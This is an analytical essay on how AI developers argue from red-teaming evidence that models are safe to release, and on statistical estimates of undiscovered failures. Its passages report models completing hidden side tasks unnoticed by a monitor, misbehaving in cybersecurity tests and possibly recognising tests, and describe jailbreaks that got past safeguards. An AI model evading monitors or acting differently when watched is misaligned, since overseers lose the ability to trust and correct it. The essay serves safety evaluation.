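OpenAI makes its case for releasing GPT-6 Astra mainly by comparing it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Astra's system card, also from September 2026, OpenAI calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than Sol. It bases this claim on offline tests, internal and external jailbreak testing, and fixes for the problems testers found. OpenAI also retested jailbreaks from earlier periods and ran new rounds of automated red teaming. In its safety overview, OpenAI says Astra responded more safely to difficult requests taken from real use and human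 red teamers.

These statements rank the two models but don't include the number of attempts, the hours spent or the success rates. "Significantly more robust" would fit a fall in attack success rate from 60 to 30 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent, but the remaining risks to users would be very different. The card does include a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

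Google DeepMind's argument is more about what a model can do. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four domains: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In each of the four domains, the company asks whether the model has reached a "critical capability level", at which severe harm becomes a realistic concern. A lower alert threshold gives early warning. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the later Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level.

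Version 3.1 of the framework, which Google DeepMind dates to 17 April 2026, adds an intermediate step. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that "tracked capability levels" now trigger assessment and mitigation when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical. This makes the decision less all-or-nothing. It also means the company has to set more thresholds, and each one needs a test that can show whether a model has crossed it.

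### Arguing that the model lacks the dangerous ability

A jailbreak can't make a model help design a new pathogen if the model lacks the ability, so undiscovered jailbreaks matter much less. That makes a lack of ability the strongest reason a developer can give for release. Developers also use it to decide how much protection a model needs. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 roughly the same cyber safeguards as two older models because it was much weaker at cyber tasks than Mythos 5.

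The argument works only if testers have brought out the model's full ability and the threshold is clear. Both conditions become harder to meet as models improve. Anthropic's biology framework has two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In the card for Fable 5, Anthropic called its decision on biology a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It later judged, "with some uncertainty", that Fable 5.1 had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

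Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the Mythos 5.2 system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the higher biology threshold, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have put it above. The objection is reasonable, because without a stated number, outsiders can't tell whether 15 days was close to the threshold, and Anthropic can decide what counts as too much after seeing the result.

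A test score that crosses a risk threshold may also be inconclusive. Anthropic tested how well a variant of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training could run influence campaigns, and the variant scored within the range for the higher tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test appeared too easy to separate strong models from one another. Both reasons are sensible, but they mean that Anthropic had no test that could show whether the model had crossed the threshold.

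### Arguing that the model is no worse than its predecessor

Comparing a new model with the previous one is useful because the previous one has already been in use. If millions of people used it for months without serious harm, that experience covers situations no tester would think of, and a successor that behaves at least as well should be acceptable too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar argument. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying properties.

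The conclusion can be no more reliable than the assessment of the earlier model. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on 24 July 2026. In its August risk report, it raised its overall assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The baseline that supported the argument had become less certain, although Opus 5 itself had not changed.

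New models also don't improve on every measure. With direct access, Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33 per cent of harmful requests and Fable 5 on 3.06 per cent. Another test measured how often a model could complete a hidden side task without a monitoring system noticing. In one setting, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22 per cent of the time, while the older Mythos Preview had reached 15 per cent against a weaker monitor. In a second setting, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the older model. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better at undermining oversight. That may be right, but the argument now depends on how Anthropic weighs mixed results.

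Risk can also rise when a new model's safeguards are only as robust as the old one's. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards held up about as well as Fable 5's against the automated attacker, but Fable 5.1 was better at writing exploits, so an attacker who got past its safeguards would gain more. To keep the risk constant, developers need to improve safeguards as models become more capable.

### Arguing that the failures have been repaired

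Developers can also show that known attacks no longer work. OpenAI gives the fullest account of this. For GPT-5.6, it improved its safeguards against universal jailbreaks found by intensive automated red teaming, and for Astra it strengthened the model's own refusals as well. It keeps old jailbreaks as regression tests to check that fixed problems have not come back. The argument is strongest when it covers the whole process, since several rounds of search and repair should leave an attacker with fewer easy options than one round would.

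Claude Fable 5 shows how such a process can miss an important failure. Before its release in June 2026, outsiders attacked its safeguards in a public bug bounty. SC Media reported that about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks and no universal jailbreak. In Anthropic's internal tests, the automated attacker succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time, compared with 56.6 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

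After the release, the discovery of a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic withdrew access to the model. It restored access around 1 July with a new classifier, a program that detects and blocks harmful exchanges. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the classifier blocked the jailbreak "in over 99% of cases".

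Even if the bug bounty's findings were all accurate, they did not support a conclusion as strong as "robust enough". The 99 per cent figure also applies to only one technique, and its meaning depends on which cases Anthropic tried and how varied they were.

### Arguing that other safeguards make the remaining failures tolerable

No developer claims to have found every failure, but they argue that those remaining will do little harm because other safeguards will catch them. OpenAI combines refusals by the model, classifiers around it, and later detection and disruption of misuse. Anthropic says in its November launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that strong safeguards against misuse allow it to offer Fable to everyone.

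When Fable's classifiers flag a request, a less capable model usually answers it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, flagged cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic had already used this fallback to justify releasing Fable 5.1. It argued that because the classifiers reacted consistently in all its tests of cyber ability, users would get results nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8, and the release would give attackers nothing new. This is a good argument for requests that the classifiers catch, but the tests measured cyber skill, so they are weaker evidence about users who are trying to avoid detection.

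Layering safeguards doesn't always increase protection. In Fable 5.1, a quick check of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes only what it flags to a slower, more careful classifier. Suppose, for illustration, that the first stage flags 99 per cent of harmful requests and the second blocks 99 per cent of those it receives. Together they block about 98 per cent, slightly less than either would alone, because a request that slips past the first stage never reaches the second. The arrangement still reduces cost and false alarms. For more protection, the developer needs layers that can each stop a request independently, such as refusals by the model itself, and evidence that the same attack does not defeat them all. The same condition applied to the camera and radar in the automotive example.

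The layers of safeguards also have to be working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review by the cybersecurity blogger at ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised its past assessment of risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Red teaming before release is unlikely to reveal such a problem if the safeguard works during the test but fails at some point afterwards.

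### Claims about failures that nobody has found

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closest to a safety case. For misalignment, it divides the argument into eight claims and gives supporting claims for several of them. One is that severe misalignment affecting the model's behaviour in general, but undetected so far, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training processes, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment.

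This answers part of the criticism by Feakins and colleagues that developers go straight from evidence to conclusion. A reader who doubts the training analysis can see which claim would weaken if that analysis were wrong. Another of the eight claims is that the threat modelling is sufficient, meaning roughly that Anthropic has considered the right ways for things to go wrong. This corresponds to an automotive developer's claim that its scenarios cover the ODD. If Anthropic's threat modelling is not sufficient, the other claims lose much of their value. Anthropic also lists reasons for doubt, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

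The main claims use words such as "unlikely" and "low" where an automotive safety case might use deaths per hour. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate the probability of an unknown misalignment, so a precise figure could be misleading. But one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean one in 20 and another may take it to mean one in 10,000, and only the second may be acceptable for a catastrophic harm.

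### What outside rules ask for

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its signatories must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

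Under the Code, red teaming is one of several evaluation methods. Signatories must evaluate models rigorously, using qualified teams with adequate resources, and their safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. They must also define measurable risk tiers in advance, with a safety margin, and decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Their report to the EU's AI Office must justify this decision and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Describing these conditions is especially useful for red-team evidence, because a new attack technique or a more capable model can invalidate an old result.

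METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might put such duties into practice. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it for an imaginary company. The draft covers how effective safeguards are, what qualifications testers have and what role independent assessors play. An earlier version also provides for reporting serious incidents and reviewing the framework at least once a year.

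Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for both the California law and the EU Code. Developers have also made voluntary commitments, and Anthropic reports that these overlap considerably on safety and security.

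Neither the EU Code nor the California law requires a measure of coverage. A developer can comply without estimating what share of possible attacks its red team tried, or how likely the next attacker is to find something new. UN Regulation No. 185 at least requires car manufacturers to state a coverage metric and a target of their own choosing. A similar rule for language models would require a developer to explain, for instance, why it tested seven languages and what it assumes about the others.

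### Is red teaming too loosely defined to support these claims?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and colleagues argued that "red-teaming" covered too many different activities for the term to offer much assurance. They compared published cases and found that teams differed in their purpose, what they tested, their time and resources, and what happened to the results. A company could say it had red-teamed a model whether it had held a short public event or employed specialists for months. Feffer and colleagues saw value in the practice but warned that presenting it as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

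Reporting has improved since then. The Fable 5.1 card names its outside testers and gives the hours or number of prompts for some of them. Anthropic also runs its automated attacker on tasks where a program checks whether the attack achieved its goal. The criticism still applies to claims of robustness without such details, and to the missing denominators and stopping rules.

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang et al., 2025) responds to red teaming's lack of focus. It argues that red teams should prioritize testing a product against its own safety specification, a clear statement of what the product must not do, over testing it against abstract ethical principles. A bank's chatbot and a chemistry assistant would then have different tests, and testers would have a basis for deciding whether a response was a failure. The paper also argues that testers should imitate realistic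 attackers and examine the whole system, including measures such as detecting and banning malicious users.

In the running example, a specification would help the tester decide which of the 60 failures count and which belong together, but it would not show that the 50 cells represent real use. The specification can also be wrong. None of Trajectory Labs' 11 candidate breaks breached Anthropic's policy, yet four ended with a working exploit. Under ISO 21448, this may be an insufficiency in the specification. Red teams should also record harmful outcomes that the specification allows, because they could miss such cases if they test only against the specification.

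## Estimating undiscovered failures from the rate of new ones

Red-team reports usually count the failures that testers found, but statisticians who estimate undiscovered failures are more interested in how often testing still turns up new ones. Suppose testers A and B each run a system 1,000 times and report the same 12 failure types. Tester A saw each type five times, while tester B saw each only once. Tester A has probably found most of what this kind of test can find, because the same problems kept recurring. Every failure that tester B saw was new, so more runs would probably reveal more types. A safety case that lists only the 12 types and their repairs would not show this difference.

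### The Good–Turing estimate

The Good–Turing estimate uses this idea to estimate the missing mass, which is the chance that the next draw is of a new type. Alan Turing developed it while working to break the Enigma code in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, but Good later forgot the details.

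A short argument gives the same result. Suppose a tester makes n + 1 independent test runs, all drawn from the same source, and classes each run as either "no failure" or one of the failure types. The last run is of a new type exactly when no other run has that type. Because the order of independent runs doesn't matter, every run is equally likely to be the only one of its type. The probability that the last run is of a new type is therefore the expected number of types seen exactly once among all n + 1 runs, divided by n + 1.

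The algebra confirms this. Take a type with probability p. The chance that n draws all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so it contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. The chance that it appears exactly once in n + 1 draws is (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ, because any of the n + 1 draws could be the one that hits it. Dividing by n + 1 gives the same expression for every type, and adding up the types gives an exact identity, which *Forking* (2026) derives for the possible continuations of a text:

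expected missing mass after n draws = expected number of types seen once in n + 1 draws / (n + 1)

A tester who has only n draws uses the approximation

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. On average this is slightly too high, by at most 1/n. The tester doesn't need to know how many types exist or how common each one is, which makes the estimate attractive for systems whose failures nobody can list in advance.

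### What the estimate gives for the invented campaign

In the running example, 1,000 runs produced 60 failures of 12 types, and 4 of those types occurred only once. If each run is a draw, the estimated chance that the next run shows a new failure type is 4/1,000, or 0.4 per cent. If each failure is a draw, the estimated chance that the next failure is of a new type is 4/60, or 6.7 per cent.

The per-run figure estimates risk, meaning how often the system will fail in a way that nobody has seen. The per-failure figure estimates how complete the list of failure types is, and here the 12 known types account for about 93 per cent of the failures that this source of tests would produce. If the same 60 failures had come from a million runs, the per-failure figure would still be 6.7 per cent, but the per-run figure would fall to 0.0004 per cent. If a red team reports its failures by type but leaves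 out the number of attempts, readers can calculate only the per-failure figure.

The developer then repaired the system and saw no failures in 1,000 new runs. If the repairs removed the 12 known types and changed nothing else, new types should have appeared in about four of those runs. With a true rate of 0.4 per cent, 1,000 runs would produce no failures less than 2 per cent of the time. So the estimate may have been too high, the repairs may also have removed some undiscovered types, or the new runs may have been done under easier conditions.

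An estimate based on four types can easily be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

For 1,000 runs and 95 per cent confidence (γ = 0.05), the margin is about 16 percentage points, so the guarantee shows only that the missing mass is below about 16.5 per cent. Shrinking the margin to one percentage point would take about 257,000 runs. The guarantee covers the worst case, and errors are usually much smaller. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) cites a proof that, for estimating a whole distribution, the method always does nearly as well as an estimator with prior information about the true probabilities. Even so, quoting 0.4 per cent without a margin in a safety case would overstate the precision that 1,000 runs can provide.

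### How much driving data it takes to see every scenario type

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, ask when engineers can stop collecting driving data. They treat this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many random football pictures someone must buy to fill an album. Each scenario type, such as a cut-in or a lane change, corresponds to a different picture in the album, and each recorded scenario corresponds to buying one picture.

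The engineers sort their recordings into types and count how common each type is. They then add an imaginary type that nobody has seen and give it a probability, such as 1 in 10,000. They use a simulation to estimate how many recordings they would need for a 99 per cent chance of seeing every type at least once, including the imaginary one. If they already have more recordings than that and have found no such new type, they can stop collecting.

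The table gives the results for a motorway with 45 known types, alongside a simple formula.

| Probability p of the unseen type | Recordings needed, by simulation | −ln(0.01) / p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,594 | 4,605 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,561 | 46,052 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 512,982 | 460,517 |

The formula follows from the chance of missing a type in n independent draws, (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. Setting this equal to 1 minus the desired confidence and solving for n gives

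n ≈ −ln(1 − confidence) / p

At 95 per cent confidence this is about 3/p, which reliability engineers call the rule of three. In the bottom row, the simulation result is about 11 per cent above the formula. This is odd, because the known types are far more common than the imaginary one and so should hardly affect the result. A city distribution with 30 types gave 458,658 recordings for the same probability, almost exactly as the formula predicts.

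The formula also answers the engineers' question more directly. For the city with 30 types, ruling out an unseen type that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes 62,250 recordings by the simulation and 4,605 by the formula. The simulation's figure is higher because it also includes the recordings needed for every rare type the engineers have already seen to appear.

Three of the four distributions in the study are invented. The fourth has six types and comes from American driving data. People had defined those types by hand, so the data couldn't reveal a new one. This hardly affects the numbers, which depend mostly on p and the confidence level, but the study did not show the method finding a gap in a real catalogue.

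With 50,000 recordings, the engineers in the motorway example could say with 99 per cent confidence that no unseen type was as common as 1 in 10,000. That could be true even if many rarer types were missing from their catalogue. Suppose that traffic contains 1,000 unusual types of situation, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. After 50,000 recordings, about 607 of them would still be unseen, and together they would make up 0.6 per cent of all traffic situations. The Good–Turing estimate would also be 0.6 per cent (303/50,000), because about 303 of the unusual types would have appeared exactly once.

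The method also covers situations, not failures, so a database with 5,000 cut-ins doesn't show whether the car handles them. Hauer and colleagues deliberately leave open how many tests each scenario type needs, and warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the types found in mountains.

### Software testing as species discovery

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs to make another program fail. Each input corresponds to an insect and each kind of behaviour to a species. The central hypothesis is that almost all the information about undiscovered species comes from the rare species already found. Common species add very little because a tester would have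 found them anyway.

In one example, a fuzzer tested a library that reads image files. Each species was a path through the program's code combined with whether the program crashed. The library never crashed. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

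The time since the last discovery was misleading. The fuzzer had found its latest new path 18 minutes before the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds before the 24-hour mark. A tester relying on these times would have thought the search was further from finished at 24 hours, although the rate of new paths had fallen to about a ninth of its earlier level. Red teams that stop after a few days without a new jailbreak rely on a similar signal.

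This approach can provide some evidence even when testers see no failures. Any crash would be a new species, so the chance of a crash is no higher than the chance of a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good–Turing estimate therefore bounds the probability that the next input exposes an error. In the running example, the developer could classify the 1,000 clean runs by what the car did, such as braking early or swerving within its lane. If seven kinds of behaviour occurred only once, the estimated chance of a new kind of behaviour, harmful or not, would be 0.7 per cent per run.

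Böhme also estimated the total number of species with a formula called Chao1:

total ≈ types found + f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If 2 of the 12 failure types in the running example had occurred twice, the formula would give 12 + 16/4, or 16 types in total. Totals are harder to estimate than the missing mass, because there may be any number of types that almost never occur. Böhme's figures for the image library imply a total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours but only about 5,200 after 24 hours. By the end of a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392.

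Böhme notes that these estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. For example, a program that attacks a language model only in English gives no estimate of the failures in Zulu, however long it runs. The method also assumes that the same input always belongs to the same species, which is untrue of a language model that samples words at random. For unpredictable programs, Böhme treats the random choices as part of the input. With a language model, a draw would then be a prompt together with one random response.

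### When the search learns from what it finds

Many fuzzers change the distribution they draw inputs from as they run. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations, which makes nearby discoveries more likely, an effect called adaptive bias. Human red teams do the same when they vary a promising jailbreak.

In the running example, suppose the tester follows up each of the four one-off failures with a few variations and triggers each one again. No failure type has now occurred exactly once, so the estimate drops from 0.4 per cent to zero, although the tester has learned nothing about other types.

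Böhme's 2018 experiments with a fuzzer of this kind on six programs suggested that the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the search went on. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for fixed sources "systematically and substantially" underestimate the risk when the search is adaptive. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches the permitted level may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk down to that level.

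The estimate can also be much too high, because one input may reach hundreds of connected pieces of code and the usual formula counts each of them separately. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a hypothetical program whose 100th run enters a rarely used section. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, which gives an estimate of 10.21, an impossible value for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one element seen once, and 3 of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3 per cent. On eight real programs with a fixed source, their method had about a fifth of the usual formula's error. The same correction would suit a driving test in which a car fails to detect a cyclist, brakes late and then swerves into another lane, because a tester might record three new failure types from that one test.

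Adaptive search remained a problem even with this correction. Reset, an existing method for adaptive fuzzers, gave estimates at least 100 times too low for every program. Lee and Böhme's own method gave estimates roughly 30 times too high on average. Overestimating is safer, but with an error this large a developer may keep testing long after reaching the target.

Adaptive bias may fade once a search has made the easy discoveries. Some researchers have proposed waiting to estimate until the number of types seen once equals the number seen twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) published a plan to test this proposal in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. They plan to compare fuzzers with and without feedback, and to use artificial programs in which every part is known to be reachable. They caution that the bias could also level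 off or grow again.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by splitting their testing budget between an adaptive search, which is better for finding failures, and a separate set of random runs from a fixed source, which is better for estimating how many remain. For the safety case, they should base the estimate on the random runs alone.

### Drawing from users instead of a fuzzer

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, replace the fuzzer with people who try a product before its general release, which brings the testing closer to real use. Their estimate is again the number of defects seen once divided by the number of draws, but each draw is now a user's encounter with a defect. A flaw on the sign-in screen counts for more than one in an obscure menu because more users encounter it. If the testers use the product as later customers will, the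 developer doesn't need to work out an operational profile separately.

This is an improvement for release decisions, but the paper overstates the result in two ways. First, it presents the result as the share of users who will meet an undiscovered defect. Every draw in its simulation is an encounter with a defect, so the result corresponds to the 4/60 in the running example, not to 4/1,000. To estimate the share of all users, the developer must also count those who had no problem. Leaving them out makes the estimate too high, which errs on the side of caution.

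The paper also calls the estimate a "conservative upper bound". Readers of a safety case would normally take this to mean that the true value is very unlikely to be higher. The paper proves only the weaker claim that the estimate is at least as high as the true value on average. Its simulation of 20 equally common defects shows the difference.

| Encounters with a defect | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples in which the estimate reached the true value |
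|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

With 25 encounters, the "upper bound" was below the true value in 47 per cent of samples. With 100 encounters, it was at or above the true value in 89 per cent, but in about that share of samples all 20 defects had already appeared, so the true value was zero and any estimate would have reached it. In the remaining samples, at least one defect was missing. Each defect made up 5 per cent of encounters, so the true value was at least 5 per cent. To reach that, the estimate would have needed five defects seen exactly once, but the average was less than one. The estimate was therefore almost always too low when any defect remained undiscovered.

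Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and suggest adding a margin for sampling error. A safety case should include that margin if it presents the estimate as a bound. With only 25 or 50 encounters, McAllester and Ortiz's margin would be so wide that the result would be of little use.

Repairing a defect can make the estimate out of date. A crash at sign-in, for example, prevents users from meeting defects in the rest of the product. The paper argues that the estimate automatically covers these hidden defects, because no more users can reach them than reach the sign-in crash. This works for the product in its current state. But suppose that 30 per cent of users reported the crash. Because it occurred many times, it adds nothing to the count of defects seen once. When the developer fixes it, those users can get past sign-in, and all of them may meet another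 defect. The paper explicitly makes no claim about how one estimate relates to the next, so the developer needs fresh data after a repair like this.

So far, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas have tested the method only on simulated data. It needs automatic records of how many users encountered each defect. Public bug archives are unsuitable because people usually report a defect once, however many users it affects, which makes almost every defect look rare.

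### Blind-spot mass

Seeing a situation once may not be enough to trust a learned system in it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore extends the missing mass to situations with too little data. The blind-spot mass is the total probability of situations that occur fewer than τ times in the sample. With τ = 1 it is the ordinary missing mass, and with τ = 5 it also includes situations seen one to four times.

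The measure is useful because a good average result can hide weak performance in rare situations. If the blind-spot mass is 10 per cent, and a system is right 99 per cent of the time in well-covered situations but only 80 per cent of the time elsewhere, its overall accuracy is still 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 80, or 97.1 per cent.

The paper reports a blind-spot mass of about 95 per cent at τ = 5 for data from wrist-worn motion sensors, and the same figure for 275 hospital admissions. The authors take the match as evidence that poor coverage is a general feature of machine learning in use. This evidence is weak because, although they present the measure as a Good–Turing method, they treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, which gives every unseen situation a probability of zero. The 95 per cent is therefore the share of recorded samples that fell into situations with at most four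 samples each.

That share depends heavily on how finely the researchers divide the data. They first divided a public data set of 1,533 short recordings into 14 activities, such as walking. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44 situations, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time, although the recordings were the same. The 95 per cent figure comes from a still finer division.

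### Grouping, dependence and severity

Failure types raise the same difficulty, as the 60 failures in the running example show.

| Grouping of the 60 failures | Types | Types seen once | Chance that the next run shows a new type | Chance that the next failure is of a new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All count as one type | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| The tester's 12 types | 12 | 4 | 0.4% | 6.7% |
| Every failure case is its own type | 60 | 60 | 6% | 100% |

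Treating every failure as its own type or all failures as one type is unreasonable, but many groupings between these extremes are defensible, and a developer under pressure to release has a reason to prefer the broad ones. The developer should therefore fix the counting rule before testing and show how the estimate changes under a finer rule. A sensible rule would put two failures in the same type only if the same repair is expected to remove both.

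Draws must also be independent. If the 1,000 runs consist of ten traffic situations with 100 small variations of each, they are closer to ten independent draws than to 1,000. Failures will tend to repeat within each situation, so few types will occur only once and the estimate will be misleadingly low. Users can cause the same problem, such as when thousands of people copy one prompt from social media.

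The basic estimate also ignores severity. The 0.4 per cent could consist entirely of jerky braking, or it could include running over a pedestrian. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each situation by its consequences, but a developer cannot weight a failure type that nobody has imagined. The developer can estimate minor and serious failures separately, but there are usually too few serious ones to give a useful estimate. With n runs, the smallest estimate above zero is 1/n, so 1,000 runs cannot distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 10 million. If no type has occurred exactly once, the formula gives zero, which is too optimistic. Lee and Böhme replace that zero with one, so the estimate never falls below 1/n. Under that rule, a developer who treated each hour of driving as one run would need at least ten million hours to reach the EU's indicative level of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

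## How much failure-free testing can prove about rare failures

Reliability engineers give much more weight to a failure than to a clean result. Suppose a developer claims that its car will cause less than one death in ten million hours, the EU's indicative level, and a test car kills someone within its first 1,000 hours. If the claim were true, the chance of a death that early would be less than 1 in 10,000, so the claim is almost certainly false. If the 1,000 hours pass without a death, the developer has learned very little, because a car a thousand times more dangerous than claimed would pass the same test nine times out of ten.

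On this view, discovered failures can refute a safety claim, but only failure-free exposure to realistic inputs can support a numerical one. In the running example, the developer can't use the 60 failures and their repairs to estimate how often the repaired system will fail, but can use the 1,000 clean runs afterwards to put an upper limit on that rate.

### The rule of three

The calculation that showed how many recordings rule out an unseen scenario type also puts an upper limit on a failure rate. If p is the chance of failure on each run, the tester finds the p at which n independent clean runs in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

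(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. For the 1,000 clean runs, the rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.3 per cent, or about one failure in 333 runs, with 95 per cent confidence.

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a system that fails on 0.3 per cent of runs would pass this test one time in 20, and a worse system would pass less often. This is different from a 95 per cent probability that the tested system's failure rate is below 0.3 per cent, because that probability would also depend on what the tester knew beforehand.

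One failure in the 1,000 runs would raise the limit to about 0.47 per cent. If the developer repairs the fault, the count of runs restarts from zero unless separate evidence shows that the repair did no harm elsewhere.

For a car, hours are a more natural unit than runs. The chance of t failure-free hours at a failure rate of λ per hour is e^(−λt), so the developer needs t = 3/λ for about 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour therefore takes about 3 × 10⁷ failure-free hours, which is 3,400 years for one car or almost three and a half years for 1,000 cars driving day and night. Ten million hours without a death would give only 63 per cent confidence that the rate is below one death per ten million hours.

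### Testing on realistic inputs

The limit applies only to inputs from the same source as the test runs. To make a claim about real use, the tester has to sample from the operational profile, so that each kind of input is as common in the tests as in service. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. But they cite industrial projects that tested on representative inputs and later confirmed their predictions in service.

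Suppose a car fails in 2 per cent of its encounters with pedestrians on rainy nights and in no other situation. If these encounters make up 1 per cent of the test runs, the car fails on 0.02 per cent of runs and has an 82 per cent chance of passing all 1,000. In a rainy city where they make up 20 per cent of runs, it would fail on 0.4 per cent, which is above the limit the test appeared to establish.

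A developer who knows how the tests differ from real use can correct for this. If no situation is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the tests, so its upper limit becomes 3k/n. In the wet city, k is 20 and the limit rises to 6 per cent. If a situation never occurs in the tests, no finite k applies, and the failure-free runs prove nothing about how the system handles it.

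### Why testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates

In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* against relying on tests for software such as aircraft controls. They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹. At that limit, the system would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Testers would wait an average of about 1.1 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

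They then examined two possible shortcuts. One is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how the failure rate falls as engineers remove faults. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs in all to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. The figures for five other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

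The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams each write a version of the program, and the system follows the majority. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions and the programs run once a second. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the developer only has to test each version for its own, much more common failures. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the rate could be as high as 1 in 100 per hour. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

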